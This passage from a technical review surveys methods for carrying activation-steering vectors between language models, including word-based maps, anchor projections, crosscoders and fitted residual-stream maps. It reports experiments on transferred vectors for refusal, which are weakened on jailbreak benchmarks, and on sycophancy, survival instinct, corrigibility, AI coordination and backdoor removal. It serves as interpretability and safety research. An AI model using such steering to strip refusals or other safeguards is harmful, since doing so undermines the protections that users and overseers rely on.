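The Llama 3 experiments transferred vectors for seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting changes to one's goals), hallucination, preference for short-term reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. Vectors from the 1B and 3B models steered the 8B model, and vectors from the 1B and 8B models steered the 3B model. Each test question offered two answers, and the experiments measured how likely the model was to choose the one that showed the behaviour. The GPT-2 experiments subtracted transferred toxicity vectors while the model continued 1,199 prompts known to elicit toxic text.

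In most cases, the carried vectors had effects similar to those of the target model's own vectors. The results appear as graphs, without recovery figures, so it is hard to say how much weaker the effects were in the exceptions. The comparison also lacks random or shuffled vectors, and shifting a model's preference between two offered answers is easier than changing what it writes. The carried vectors kept some recognisable content. The 3B model's own vector for short-term reward is closest to tokens such as "straightforward" and "simple", and the one carried from the 8B model is closest to "straightforward", "simpler" and "immediate".

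### Following words back through the later layers

Unembedding vectors describe how directions affect words at the end of the model. In earlier layers, the same direction may have a different effect, because the remaining layers transform it first. Suppose a model has two numbers per hidden state, the unembedding vector for "dog" is (1, 0), and the remaining layers rotate every hidden state by 90 degrees, from (x, y) to (−y, x). Adding (1, 0) before those layers adds (0, 1) after them, which has no effect on the score for "dog". Adding (0, −1) instead raises the score, because it becomes (1, 0).

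Murphy and Brostow correct for these layers with a technique called the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian J is a matrix that records how a small change in the hidden state at one layer changes the final hidden state. In a real model it depends on the text, so they average it over positions and over 256 passages from Wikipedia. If u is a word's unembedding vector, the direction at the earlier layer that most increases the word's score is

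v = Jᵀu.

In the example, this formula gives (0, −1). Computing v for every word produces a set of directions that Murphy and Brostow call the model's J-space.

The rotations described at the start of this article are between the J-spaces of language models. Murphy and Brostow fitted each rotation on 6,000 words and used it to carry vectors for 300 other words, none of which shared a stem with the fitting words. In middle layers, the side effects of carried and native vectors had a rank correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.85 for the best linear map. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched words, the correlation was zero or slightly negative.

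They also tested a linear map between plain unembedding vectors, which is close to Emb2Emb. It scored 0.68 in both middle and late layers, but only 0.44 to 0.48 a fifth to a third of the way through the model, where the J-space rotation reached about 0.85. So Emb2Emb's argument about the running sum seems to hold reasonably well from the middle layers on, but not in earlier ones.

These correlations measure whether carried and native vectors favour the same other words, but not how strongly they promote the intended word. Murphy and Brostow measured the intended effect more directly in models that handle images. In one test, they gave Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about pictures, two copies of a dog photograph side by side and added a vector for "elephant minus dog" to one half inside the model. Across 24 such pairs of held-out objects, with vectors carried over from four language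 models, the model named the new object in the steered half 92% of the time. The rate was 100% with its own vectors and 0% with vectors carried by a shuffled rotation.

The carried vectors worked less well elsewhere. In the image generator SDXL, vectors from language models produced the new object in 55% of images, compared with 89% for SDXL's own vectors and at most 0.2% for the controls. In image classifiers trained without any text, they had only 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors.

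Together, these tests meet most of the earlier conditions for strong evidence of shared structure. But all the concepts tested are objects or single words, whose directions come from the vocabulary, unlike refusal and sycophancy, which do not correspond to one word.

### Describing a direction by its angles to 300 texts

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, used whole texts as reference points in a four-step method. Their anchors are 300 short prompts from 15 public benchmarks, including general knowledge questions, film reviews, mathematics problems and harmful requests.

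The method first runs the 300 anchor texts through every model and records the hidden state at each text's last token, at one chosen layer. It subtracts the model's average over the anchors from each hidden state and scales the result to length 1. It then computes a steering vector in each source model from 100 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and takes the vector's cosine with each anchor. This gives a list of 300 cosines for each source model, whatever the model's width. Finally, it averages the lists from all the source models.

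The last step turns the averaged list back into a vector for the target. If c₁ to c₃₀₀ are the averaged cosines and t₁ to t₃₀₀ are the target's own anchor vectors, the carried vector is

v = c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + c₃₀₀t₃₀₀,

scaled to length 1. The target never has to process the contrasting prompts.

Wu and colleagues searched for a vector whose cosines with the anchors match the source's list. Kim and Han's weighted sum is quicker, but it doesn't generally reproduce the cosines, even when the source and target are the same model. For example, if two anchors are (1, 0), the third is (0, 1), and the steering vector is (0.6, 0.8), then the cosines are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, and the weighted sum is (1.2, 0.8). The rebuilt vector points more along the first axis than the second, unlike the original, because two of the three anchors lie on the first axis.

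With a single source model whose anchor vectors are s₁ to s₃₀₀, the carried vector is Σᵢ tᵢ(sᵢᵀv). This multiplies v by the matrix Σᵢ tᵢsᵢᵀ, which is the matrix C of the Procrustes fit, apart from the scaling of each anchor. Kim and Han's method keeps C's stretching, which the Procrustes map drops, so it strengthens directions along which the anchors differ a lot and nearly removes those along which they hardly differ.

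#### Results in a held-out model

The five models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Phi-4 and Gemma 2, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Kim and Han compared directions for ten behaviours and topics. The lists of cosines for the same behaviour had an average similarity of 0.79 between pairs of the first four models, but only 0.19 between Gemma and the others.

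For some of the ten, the high similarity may have little to do with behaviour. The toxicity direction, for example, is the difference between toxic comments and news articles, so it also reflects the difference between comments and news.

For steering, they held out Mistral and used the other four models as sources. The table gives the results for the strongest settings, with all scores multiplied by 100. Refusal is the percentage of replies that a safety classifier rated safe, sentiment runs from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive), and the emotion score is the probability of anger minus the probability of joy.

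| Test | Unsteered | Carried, −5 | Native, −5 | Random, −5 | Carried, +5 | Native, +5 | Random, +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (WildJailbreak) | 81 | 64 | 58 | 79 | 86 | 89 | 82 |
| Refusal (JailbreakBench) | 33 | 22 | 10 | 40 | 65 | 54 | 47 |
| Refusal (XSTest) | 86 | 54 | 39 | 86 | 100 | 94 | 88 |
| Sentiment | 66 | 50 | 40 | 61 | 73 | 89 | 68 |
| Emotion | −51 | −73 | −87 | −51 | −20 | 30 | −63 |

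On JailbreakBench, the carried vector had 152% of the native vector's effect in one direction and 48% in the other, measured from the unsteered model. Kim and Han emphasise the total change from −5 to +5, which was 43 points for the carried vector and 44 for the native one. These totals are close because the stronger effect in one direction offsets the weaker effect in the other.

The high figure is less impressive than it looks, because a random vector also raised refusal on JailbreakBench, from 33% to 47% at +5 and to 40% at −5. The scoring may explain this, since it counts any reply that the classifier labels safe as a refusal, and so can include incoherent replies caused by steering.

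The results at −5 are more convincing, since confusion would not make a model comply with harmful requests more often. At that setting, the carried vector recovered 48% to 74% of the native effect on all five tests, while the random vector changed no score by more than seven points. At +5, recovery was only 27% for sentiment and 38% for emotion. The carried directions for gender and racial bias did not work consistently, but neither did Mistral's own.

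Sending a random source vector through the same procedure, as Armstrong and colleagues did, would have been a better control than using a random vector in Mistral. Eighty of the 300 anchors come from safety benchmarks, so the difference between harmful and ordinary requests is probably one of the main ways the anchors vary. The method strengthens those main directions of variation, so even an unrelated vector might come out partly aligned with refusal. But it would be as likely to point away from refusal as toward it, so the fact that the results of all five tests moved the right way is some evidence against this explanation.

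The target model was also not entirely unseen, because Kim and Han chose each model's layer by how well its directions agreed with those of the other models, which requires running contrasting prompts through the target model too. This probably made little difference, since using the same relative depth in every model worked about as well in their tests of recognising behaviours in text.

Kim and Han give steering results only for Mistral, so it remains open whether carried vectors would work in Gemma, where the cosines hardly match. Classifiers trained on the other models' lists identified the correct one of ten categories for 16% of texts in Gemma, where guessing would get 10%, and for 80% to 86% in the other held-out models.

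### Translating a vector through shared features

A crosscoder learns its reference points from the hidden states that two models produce for the same texts, whereas researchers choose words and anchor texts in advance. It reconstructs each pair of states from a small shared set of active features and learns a direction in each model for every feature.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. It has 131,072 features, of which about 200 are active at a time, and they trained it on 100 million pairs of hidden states from the middle layers. To translate a steering vector from Llama to Qwen, they

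1. find the shared features whose Llama directions have the highest cosine similarity with the vector,
2. use those similarities as weights, and
3. take the weighted average of the same features' Qwen directions.

They tried this with vectors for "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" behaviour, which they had found in Llama without the crosscoder. None closely matched an existing feature. The highest cosine similarity with any feature was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination, so each translation had to combine several features.

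The translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter the user much as the original did in Llama. The main text supports this with sample replies but gives no success rate, so the result can't be compared with the recovery figures for other methods. The procedure also shares a weakness with Kim and Han's weighted sum. If several of the chosen features point in nearly the same direction, the average counts that direction several times. One could measure the loss by rebuilding the vector in Llama from the same features and comparing it with the original.

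Even perfect translation would be weaker evidence of shared structure than a successful rotation, because a crosscoder is trained to find features that help rebuild both models' states. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the features for a single model to help them find differences between models. These features included one in Qwen that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama that produces claims of American superiority.

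To check whether such features belonged to only one model, they used a separately fitted linear map to transfer the features' directions to the other model, then steered both models. Another language model rated how similar the effects were, and the reserved features often received the lowest rating. Some directions with a clear effect in one model may therefore have no counterpart in the other, although a map that fits poorly along those directions would give the same result. The crosscoder translation uses only shared features, so it would drop any part of a steering vector that has no counterpart in the other model.

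### Agreement on relations and on words

All these methods rely on a concept having similar relations to other things in both models. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) tested this on a large scale in *From Stories to Features*. They had language models write roughly two million short stories in matched pairs, one expressing a concept, such as honesty, and the other its opposite. For each of 1,036 concepts, they computed a steering vector by taking the difference between the average hidden states for the two sets of stories, using versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

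They then described each concept by its cosine similarities with the other 1,035 concepts in the same model, and compared these profiles between models. The median rank correlation was 0.987. Even one of the least consistent concepts, finding an exact closed-form solution to a problem, had a correlation of 0.868.

The words that the vectors promote matched much less well. Scherbakov and colleagues passed each vector through its model's final readout and listed the 20 tokens whose scores it raised most. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. The average overlap was 0.028 for the same concept in two models and 0.001 for different concepts. Two lists of 20 that share one token have an overlap of 1/39, or 0.026, so the models typically agreed on about one token.

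Part of this disagreement is superficial. The lists contain word fragments and tokens from many languages, and the most common scripts differ between models even though the stories were the same. Qwen's list for instant gratification includes "hurry" and "instantly", while Gemma's includes "cepat", Indonesian for "fast". When Scherbakov and colleagues kept only English words and ignored word endings, the overlap rose to 0.055, compared with 0.004 by chance.

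The method of reading the words also matters because it applies the final readout directly to a vector from a middle layer. This skips the later layers, and Murphy and Brostow's results show how much those layers can change the result. However, they also found real differences when they steered the models. When each of two models was steered with its own vector for the same word, the side effects had a rank correlation of only about 0.45. Two models can thus arrange concepts in nearly the same way and still respond somewhat differently to corresponding steering vectors.

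The 0.987 figure also needs caution because all three models read the same stories, and simple word counts could separate a concept's stories from its opposite's almost perfectly. Some of the common pattern may come from the stories' vocabulary, which any model would pick up. But replacing the 60 most distinctive words changed the direction little for eight of the ten concepts tested in Qwen, so a few distinctive words can't explain most of the pattern.

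A few broad themes also dominate the comparison. In Qwen, six directions account for 64% of the variation among the 1,036 vectors, and all six have close counterparts in the other two models. The largest separates good conduct from bad, with trust and collaboration at one end and exploitation at the other. High agreement on such themes would produce similar profiles even if the models differed in finer distinctions that a steering vector may depend on.

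Scherbakov and colleagues found that Gemma arranged concepts much as Llama and Qwen did, which casts doubt on Kim and Han's description of the same version of Gemma as an outlier whose directions only weakly match those of other families. Gemma's low similarity to the 300 anchors may come from Kim and Han's method. A few directions with very large values could dominate the hidden states of whole prompts, and so the cosines with the anchors, but subtracting matched stories would largely cancel them out. Svendsen and colleagues had already shown that models that look unrelated by cosine can match closely after a correction for stretching. However, Kim and Han also took their hidden states from a different part of the text than Scherbakov and colleagues did, so this explanation remains a guess until someone applies such a correction to the anchors.

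### What each method assumes

The methods need different things to be common to both models, and different amounts of data to line them up.

| Method | Reference points | What must correspond |
|---|---|---|
| LM-Steer | 4,000 words | Word embeddings and final hidden states, through the same map |
| Emb2Emb | 100,000 tokens | A direction's effect on words when read out immediately |
| Jacobian rotation | 6,000 words | A direction's average effect on words after the later layers |
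| Anchor projection | 300 texts | Angles between a direction and the hidden states of whole texts |
| Crosscoder | 100 million pairs of hidden states | Features that help to rebuild both models' hidden states |

Methods based on words suit behaviours that show in word choice. They have less information to use when a vector works by changing what later layers compute from the rest of the text. The Jacobian lens captures some of this effect, but only as an average over ordinary passages, so it may miss the effect of a vector that matters mainly in rare situations, such as when someone asks for help with a crime.

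Texts can represent such situations directly if the anchors include them. But with 300 anchors, the carried vector lies in a subspace of at most 300 dimensions, while Mistral's hidden states have 4,096. A crosscoder does not have this limit, but it needs far more training.

The differences in reported success between these methods are weak evidence of which assumption is best, because the researchers used different models, behaviours and scores. Murphy and Brostow came closest to a direct comparison. Besides the maps based on J-space and on plain unembeddings, they fitted maps on the models' ordinary hidden states for texts ending in each word. These also worked well, with correlations of 0.81 for a rotation and 0.89 for a linear map. At least for single words, researchers can fit a good map between hidden states without first describing those states in terms of anything else.

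## Maps fitted between residual streams, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, several groups have fitted maps directly from one model's hidden states to another's, without using words, anchor texts or shared features as intermediaries. They then apply these maps to ordinary steering vectors.

### The procedure and where it can fail

The basic procedure has six steps:

1. Run both models on the same texts and record their hidden states.
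2. Decide which source token corresponds to which target token.
3. Choose a layer in each model.
4. Fit a matrix M and usually an offset b that turn source states into target states.
5. Multiply the steering vector by M and choose how strongly to add the result.
6. Compare the effect with that of the target's native vector.

The choice of texts in step 1 affects how much a successful transfer proves. A map fitted on the same texts that define the steering vector can reproduce the native vector even if the models have nothing in common.

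In step 2, two models with the same tokenizer provide a pair of hidden states at every token, so a modest collection of texts yields millions of pairs. When the tokenizers differ, researchers often use only the last token of each text. They then fit the map to hidden states from one special position, although steering may add the vector at every token.

Poorly chosen layers in step 3 can make similar models look different, because the source layer may not yet contain information that the target layer already represents.

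A map can also pass a test in step 4 and still be wrong for steering. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) fitted least-squares maps between five models using only 128 texts, although each map had up to four million free entries. On 32 held-out texts, the nearest neighbour of a mapped state was still the right text 70% to 97% of the time, compared with 3% by chance. But telling 32 texts apart requires only the main directions in which they differ, and a steering vector may point elsewhere. *PRISM* (2026) keeps only the main directions in each model, then fits a ridge regression from a small model to a larger one of the same family. This makes the fit more stable but removes any part of a steering vector outside those directions.

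Step 5 is needed because the matrix can stretch or shrink the vector. If researchers tune the strength of each transferred vector by hand until it works well, they may overstate how well the transfer worked. Step 6 needs the control directions described earlier. Some transfers that looked successful later failed when compared with these controls.

### Maps fitted on a concept's own texts

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025), Huang, Huang and colleagues moved vectors between chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Of the eleven concepts they tested, seven were the multiple-choice behaviours that Lee and colleagues also used, and the others were harmfulness, fairness, happiness and fear. In the main experiment, they fitted a separate linear map for each concept, using the same contrasting texts that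 defined its vector. They then repeated the transfers with maps fitted on a different concept's texts.

The table gives the average probability, in percent, that the target model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour. Each cell has two numbers, one for each source model.

| Target and behaviour | Unsteered | Native vector | Carried, map from the same texts | Carried, map from another concept's texts |
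|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, coordination with other AIs | 30 | 75 | 73, 75 | 79, 80 |
| Llama 2, corrigibility | 64 | 91 | 91, 91 | 74, 84 |
| Llama 2, refusal | 74 | 89 | 89, 88 | 82, 85 |
| Qwen2, short-term reward | 49 | 68 | 67, 68 | 61, 55 |
| Qwen2, hallucination | 52 | 62 | 62, 62 | 60, 51 |
| Llama 3.1, short-term reward | 62 | 91 | 89, 90 | 87, 88 |

With maps from the same texts, the carried vectors matched the native ones almost exactly. Simple algebra can explain this. For the multiple-choice behaviours, the steering vector is the average difference between paired hidden states, s₁ with the property and s₀ without it. Each concept has at most 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 texts, while the hidden states have 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions. With fewer texts than dimensions, a least-squares map can normally convert every source state without error, so that Ms₁ = t₁ and Ms₀ = t₀ for every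 pair. Then

Mv = average of (Ms₁ − Ms₀) = average of (t₁ − t₀),

which is the native vector. This would happen even if the models had nothing in common. One could replace the source's hidden states with random numbers, a different list for each text, and the map would still produce the target's own vector.

The choice of layers fits this explanation. Huang and colleagues used layer 13 in both Llama models, about 40% of the way through, and layer 18 in Qwen2, nearly two thirds of the way. A map that relied on shared structure should have worked less well between layers at such different depths.

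The same reasoning applies to Huang and colleagues' transfer of a harmfulness vector from Qwen2 0.5B to the 7B version, which they present as evidence that weak models can steer strong ones. They fitted the map on 128 examples, and a map that fits those examples exactly can only return a weighted sum of the larger model's own differences.

Maps fitted on another concept's texts are a real test, because the fit did not use the vector's own texts. In the 18 transfers where the native vector changed the probability by at least ten points, recovery with these maps averaged 76% and ranged from −15% to 116%, whereas maps fitted on the same texts gave 92% to 107%. Much of the correspondence therefore seems to extend beyond a single concept. However, the multiple-choice concepts share a question format, and a map fitted on one of them probably captures how both models represent that format.

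Transfer was less reliable when the models had to write freely. Qwen2's own fear vector raised the fearfulness of its replies from 3.2 to 6.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the vectors transferred through another concept's map raised it only to 3.4 and 3.5. Huang and colleagues chose the strengths for these transfers by hand, from 0.5 to 20.

They also tried random matrices and, between the two Llama models, direct reuse. Both moved most of the multiple-choice probabilities to around 50%, as one would expect if the model were too disrupted to process the question. This shows that not just any matrix works. But a random matrix can also make a vector much longer, so it is a poor substitute for a control vector of equal length.

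In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors between models with up to 3 billion parameters. The vectors were for refusal and for removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the input. The researchers mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder, and had mixed or negative results with affine maps. According to *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025), Oozeer and colleagues fitted their maps on the same data that defined the vectors.

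An affine map turns a direction v into the same vector Mv at every hidden state h, but with a nonlinear map F, the resulting shift F(h + v) − F(h) depends on h. If F squares a number, for example, adding 1 to the input adds 3 to the output when the input is 1, and 21 when it is 10. A flexible map fitted on the task's own data can also produce much of the effect itself, as Su and colleagues' projectors could. If the autoencoder succeeded where affine maps failed, the correspondence between the residual streams might be nonlinear, or the autoencoder might only have learned more from the task.

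### The Linear Representation Transferability hypothesis

Bello and colleagues fitted their maps on general text. To explain why this should work, they hypothesized that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, some affine map approximately turns the hidden states at one layer of the first model into those at some layer of the second.

They imagine a universal space of features in which a text has a single representation z. Each model keeps a linear view of it, so in simplified notation

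s = P_S z + b_S and t = P_T z + b_T.

The map from s to t uses P_S⁺ to go back to the universal space and then P_T to go into the target, so M = P_T P_S⁺. Here P_S⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P_S, the closest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has.

The derivation also requires that the target model not represent whatever the source model drops from the universal space, or that the dropped part never vary independently of the rest. Otherwise no exact map exists. Bello and colleagues assume that this space has more dimensions than either model, so the source must drop some of them. Suppose z consists of refusal, sentiment and formality, and the small source model keeps only the first two. A map can carry those two to a larger model, but it can only estimate formality from them. If the formal texts in the fitting data tend to be negative, least squares will predict formality from sentiment,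 and a vector for negative sentiment will also make the larger model more formal.

As evidence for the shared features, Bello and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, each with 16,384 feature vectors. A linear map from the 9B list to the 2B list left an error of about 114, much smaller than the error for random matrices. However, feature vectors in these autoencoders normally have length 1, which would give the whole 2B list a size of √16,384 = 128. The map would then leave (114/128)², or 79%, of the list unexplained. A least-squares fit from the 9B vectors' 3,584 dimensions would leave about 78% of a random list unexplained, so this fit is no better than chance. This is probably because each autoencoder numbers its features independently, so feature 500 in one list need not correspond to feature 500 in the other. The random matrices may have given a larger error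 only because their entries were larger.

The steering experiments are a more direct test. Bello and colleagues fitted the maps on ten million tokens of general text, though for one of the chat models' maps, a third of the tokens were chat data. They transferred one refusal vector from the 2B model to the 9B model and another from the 9B to the 2B. At a range of strengths, the transferred and native vectors had similar effects on how often replies were harmless, although each data point averages only 15 samples.

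They also carried vectors for 13 multiple-choice tasks from the 2B model to the 9B model. At each steering strength, they correlated the question-by-question scores under the carried vector with those under the native vector. The average correlations ranged from 0.73 for short-term reward to 0.98 for the belief that no humans are watching. These correlations can't replace a measure of recovery, because a model answers some questions more positively than others even without steering. If neither vector had any effect, the correlation would be 1.

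Bello and colleagues also added the map's offset to the carried vector, although the offset cancels when one carries a direction. In the toy example with a shift of (5, 5), this would turn the correct vector, (0, 1), into (5, 6). A large offset would make vectors for different behaviours nearly parallel.

In a final test, Bello and colleagues picked three features from the 2B model's autoencoder: writing in capitals, mentioning dogs and writing in French. They compared the map between hidden states with one fitted from the autoencoder's feature activations to the 9B model's hidden states. The second map steered more effectively. They had predicted this because the second map doesn't have to recover the features from the hidden state first.

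### Steering Gemma into other languages

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors for 20 European languages between Gemma 2 2B and 9B in both directions. A model is unlikely to reply in German, for example, by accident, so the language of its reply is a good test of whether a transferred vector keeps its meaning.

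They fitted the maps up and down together on web text, using every token except special ones. Their objective also penalised any difference between a hidden state and the result of mapping it to the other model and back. Without such a penalty, the two maps may not undo each other. Sadeghi and Becker, who fit theirs separately, note that an inverse doesn't exist when the models differ in width.

Chen and colleagues checked the maps by running the first layers of one model, converting the hidden states, and running the remaining layers of the other. Starting in the 9B model and ending in the 2B model raised the prediction error from the 2B model's usual 2.52 to 2.73. Starting in the 2B model and ending in the 9B model gave an error of 3.28, compared with 2.36 for the 9B model alone. This is also worse than the 2B model alone, so the map from the 2B model to the 9B model loses something that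 the 2B model had.

For each language, the steering vector v was the difference between the average hidden states on tokens in that language and on English tokens, scaled to length 1. To steer, they changed each hidden state h to

h + (z̄ − h·v)v.

This sets the component of h along v to z̄, its average value in text of the desired language. They used the map only to transfer the direction v and recalculated z̄ in the target model, which required running that model on text in the language.

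The prompts were 163 requests that didn't specify a language. The table gives the percentage of replies in the desired language for eight of the 20. Without steering, that percentage was never above 1%.

| Language | 2B, native | 2B, carried from 9B | 9B, native | 9B, carried from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
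| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same map transfers some vectors almost perfectly and others hardly at all. Across all 20 languages, the 2B model replied in the desired language 54% of the time with its own vectors and 29% of the time with transferred ones. General disturbance of the model can't explain the successes, since it would not produce German for the German vector and Spanish for the Spanish one.

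The 9B model's native results look faulty. Ten languages scored 17% or less, and they are consecutive when the languages are sorted by code, from Finnish (fi) to Romanian (ro). All the others scored at least 24%. The model can answer in French, one of the ten, since the carried vector made it do so 69% of the time. The low scores therefore more likely come from a problem in making the native vectors than from anything the ten languages have in common. For the other ten languages, the native vectors averaged 58% and the carried ones 20%, so transfer was weaker from the small model to the large one than in the other direction, as expected from the hybrid test.

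Chen and colleagues found that languages more common in web text transferred better, which suggests that transfer depends on the texts used to fit the map. They suspected that these texts also explained why vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well between the chat versions of the two models. Those vectors came from the last token of a prompt, just after special tokens that mark whose turn it is, which rarely occur on web pages.

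They also looked at which features transfer between two sizes of GPT-2. They had another model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, and called a feature structural if it stayed active across the versions. An example would be a feature for the last comma in a list. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while the rest, which depend on what a sentence is about, tended to transfer either well or badly. Average success is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular vector will transfer.

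### Which layers correspond

The three studies chose their layers differently. Huang and colleagues used fixed layers. Chen and colleagues fixed a layer in the small model and chose the large model's layer whose hidden states correlated most strongly with it. For layer 20 of the 2B Gemma model, this was layer 33 of the 9B model, at about the same relative depth. Bello and colleagues also recommend similar relative depth, but they list layer 20 for both models, which is three quarters of the way through the smaller model and only halfway through the larger one.

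Transfer can apparently work even when the source and target layers are somewhat mismatched. This makes sense because neighbouring layers of a residual stream hold much of the same content. It also suggests that a target layer may have no single counterpart in the source model.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let training find the correspondence. Their method, MATCHA, builds the hidden state for each target layer from a mixture of all source layers. If xⱼ is the source's hidden state at layer j, the mixture for target layer i is

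x̃ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼxⱼ,

where the weights αᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1 for each target layer. MATCHA calculates the weights by attention. Each target layer has a learned query, and each source layer's hidden state supplies a key, so the weights can change with the prompt. A matrix and a small neural network, shared by all layers, then convert the mixture to the target's coordinates.

Sudakov and colleagues trained these maps on about a thousand conversations, using the last token of each prompt. They covered all 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The weights mostly linked layers at similar relative depths, but each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers. This band curved away from the diagonal when the models differed in depth. Pairs involving Gemma showed a less clear pattern and scored worse.

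The main comparison used the same feature map but gave each target layer input from only the source layer at the same relative depth. For maps from smaller to larger models, the nearest neighbour of a mapped state was the correct state 81% of the time with MATCHA and 69% with relative depth. MATCHA's advantage was largest when the two models came from different families. But the overlap between the two models' five most likely next tokens, a measure closer to behaviour, was only slightly higher with MATCHA (0.449) than with relative depth (0.435). So learned layer matching makes the states easier to identify without changing the predicted words much.

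The steering experiment used vectors that suppress refusal. On all three test sets, MATCHA transferred the effect better on average than the other methods, and relative depth came second. The procedure converts the recipient's hidden states into the space of the model the vector came from, adds the vector there, and converts the resulting change back. Both conversions are nonlinear and depend on the prompt, so successful transfer is weaker evidence of shared structure than it would be with one fixed matrix.

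Sudakov and colleagues conclude that the correspondence between layers is inherently many-to-many. In their tests, keeping only the most heavily weighted source layer for each target layer made retrieval much worse. However, they appear to have cut down maps already trained to use many layers, which would make retrieval worse even if a map trained with one layer worked well. The comparison with relative depth is fairer because both maps were trained in their final form. It supports mixing layers, but part of the benefit comes from MATCHA adjusting its weights to each prompt, since versions with fixed weights did worse than the full method.

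### Emotion vectors with a cosine of zero

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, tested transfer with a much stricter map. They studied Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3, vision-language models whose hidden states have the same width. In each model, they used photographs of faces to make vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Each vector was the average hidden state for one emotion minus the average for all six, with the main directions in which hidden states for neutral faces vary removed.

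The corresponding emotion vectors in Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL had an average cosine similarity of 0.00. Xing and colleagues then fitted a Procrustes rotation between the two models on 3,000 images that both processed. One version used neutral faces and the other used ImageNet photographs of objects and animals. Neither used the emotion vectors or emotion labels.

To test the vectors, they showed Qwen3-VL a face, added an emotion vector at the positions that represent the image, and asked how the person felt. The table gives the average change in log-probability for the added emotion and for the other five.

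| Vector added to Qwen3-VL | Cosine with native vector | Added emotion | Other emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 1.00 | +4.96 | −1.43 |
| Ministral-3's, copied | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Ministral-3's, randomly rotated | 0.02 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Ministral-3's, map from ImageNet | 0.47 | +3.33 | −0.45 |
| Ministral-3's, map from neutral faces | 0.70 | +4.11 | −0.77 |

An increase of 4.11 makes the emotion about 60 times as likely. Subtracting the vectors reversed the effects. In the four transfers into or out of Ministral-3, the transferred vectors recovered 69% to 89% of the native effect with the map fitted on neutral faces and 52% to 67% with the map fitted on ImageNet.

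This is close to the strongest kind of evidence for shared structure, because a rotation fitted without emotion labels transferred a specific effect, while the control directions had almost no effect. The test is narrow, since it mostly measures how strongly the model prefers one emotion word to another. But the vectors did not simply disrupt how the model processed the image, since in a test within Qwen3-VL, steering changed the predicted emotion in 47% of images and the predicted gender in only 2%.

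Xing and colleagues also averaged the aligned vectors from all three models and mapped the averages into Gemma 3, which had not contributed to them. The averaged vectors steered both the 12B and the 27B versions toward the intended emotions.

The cosine of 0.00 before mapping is no evidence against any of this, because a cosine compares coordinates one by one, which makes sense only if the coordinates have the same meaning in both models. In the quarter-turn example, the two models' refusal directions also have a cosine of zero, even though they do exactly the same thing. Most directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so separately trained models will give values near zero however much they have in common. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, a raw comparison of nearest neighbours was similarly misleading. It ranked Mamba, which is not a transformer, as the model least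 like the others, yet the best of the 20 linear maps was between Mamba and a transformer.

Fitting a rotation to the vectors themselves doesn't solve the problem. When Xing and colleagues fitted one to all six pairs of emotion vectors, the cosine rose to 0.99, but it also reached 0.87 when they replaced the vectors with random ones. With only six pairs in 4,096 dimensions, a rotation can line up almost any two sets. Fitting on five emotions and testing on the sixth is a more reliable check, and it gave a cosine of 0.30, compared with about zero for random vectors.

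Cosine can be misleading even within one model. In Qwen3-VL, emotion vectors made from stories had a cosine of only 0.25 with those made from faces, but they raised the log-probability of the added emotion by 4.77, almost as much as the face vectors did. Xing and colleagues found a likely reason by splitting each face vector into a part inside the small subspace of emotion directions that the three models share, and a remainder. The shared part held only about 35% to 41% of the vector's squared length. At equal length, it steered slightly better than the whole vector, while the remainder had almost no effect. Two vectors can therefore have a low cosine and still have similar effects, if they differ mainly in directions that later layers hardly respond to.

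Fitted maps can also weaken vectors that already have a high cosine between models. InternVL3.5 uses a language model based on Qwen3, and its face vectors had a cosine of 0.71 with Qwen3-VL's before any mapping. Copied unchanged, they raised the added emotion by 4.83, nearly the native effect, and both fitted maps made them less effective. For vectors made from stories, the map from neutral faces lowered the cosine from 0.93 to 0.27 and the effect from 4.45 to 3.13. The two models already had similar axes, probably because of their common origin, and a rotation estimated from 3,000 images could only approximate that alignment.

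## Whether shared ancestry or general disturbance explains successful transfer, 2025 to 2026

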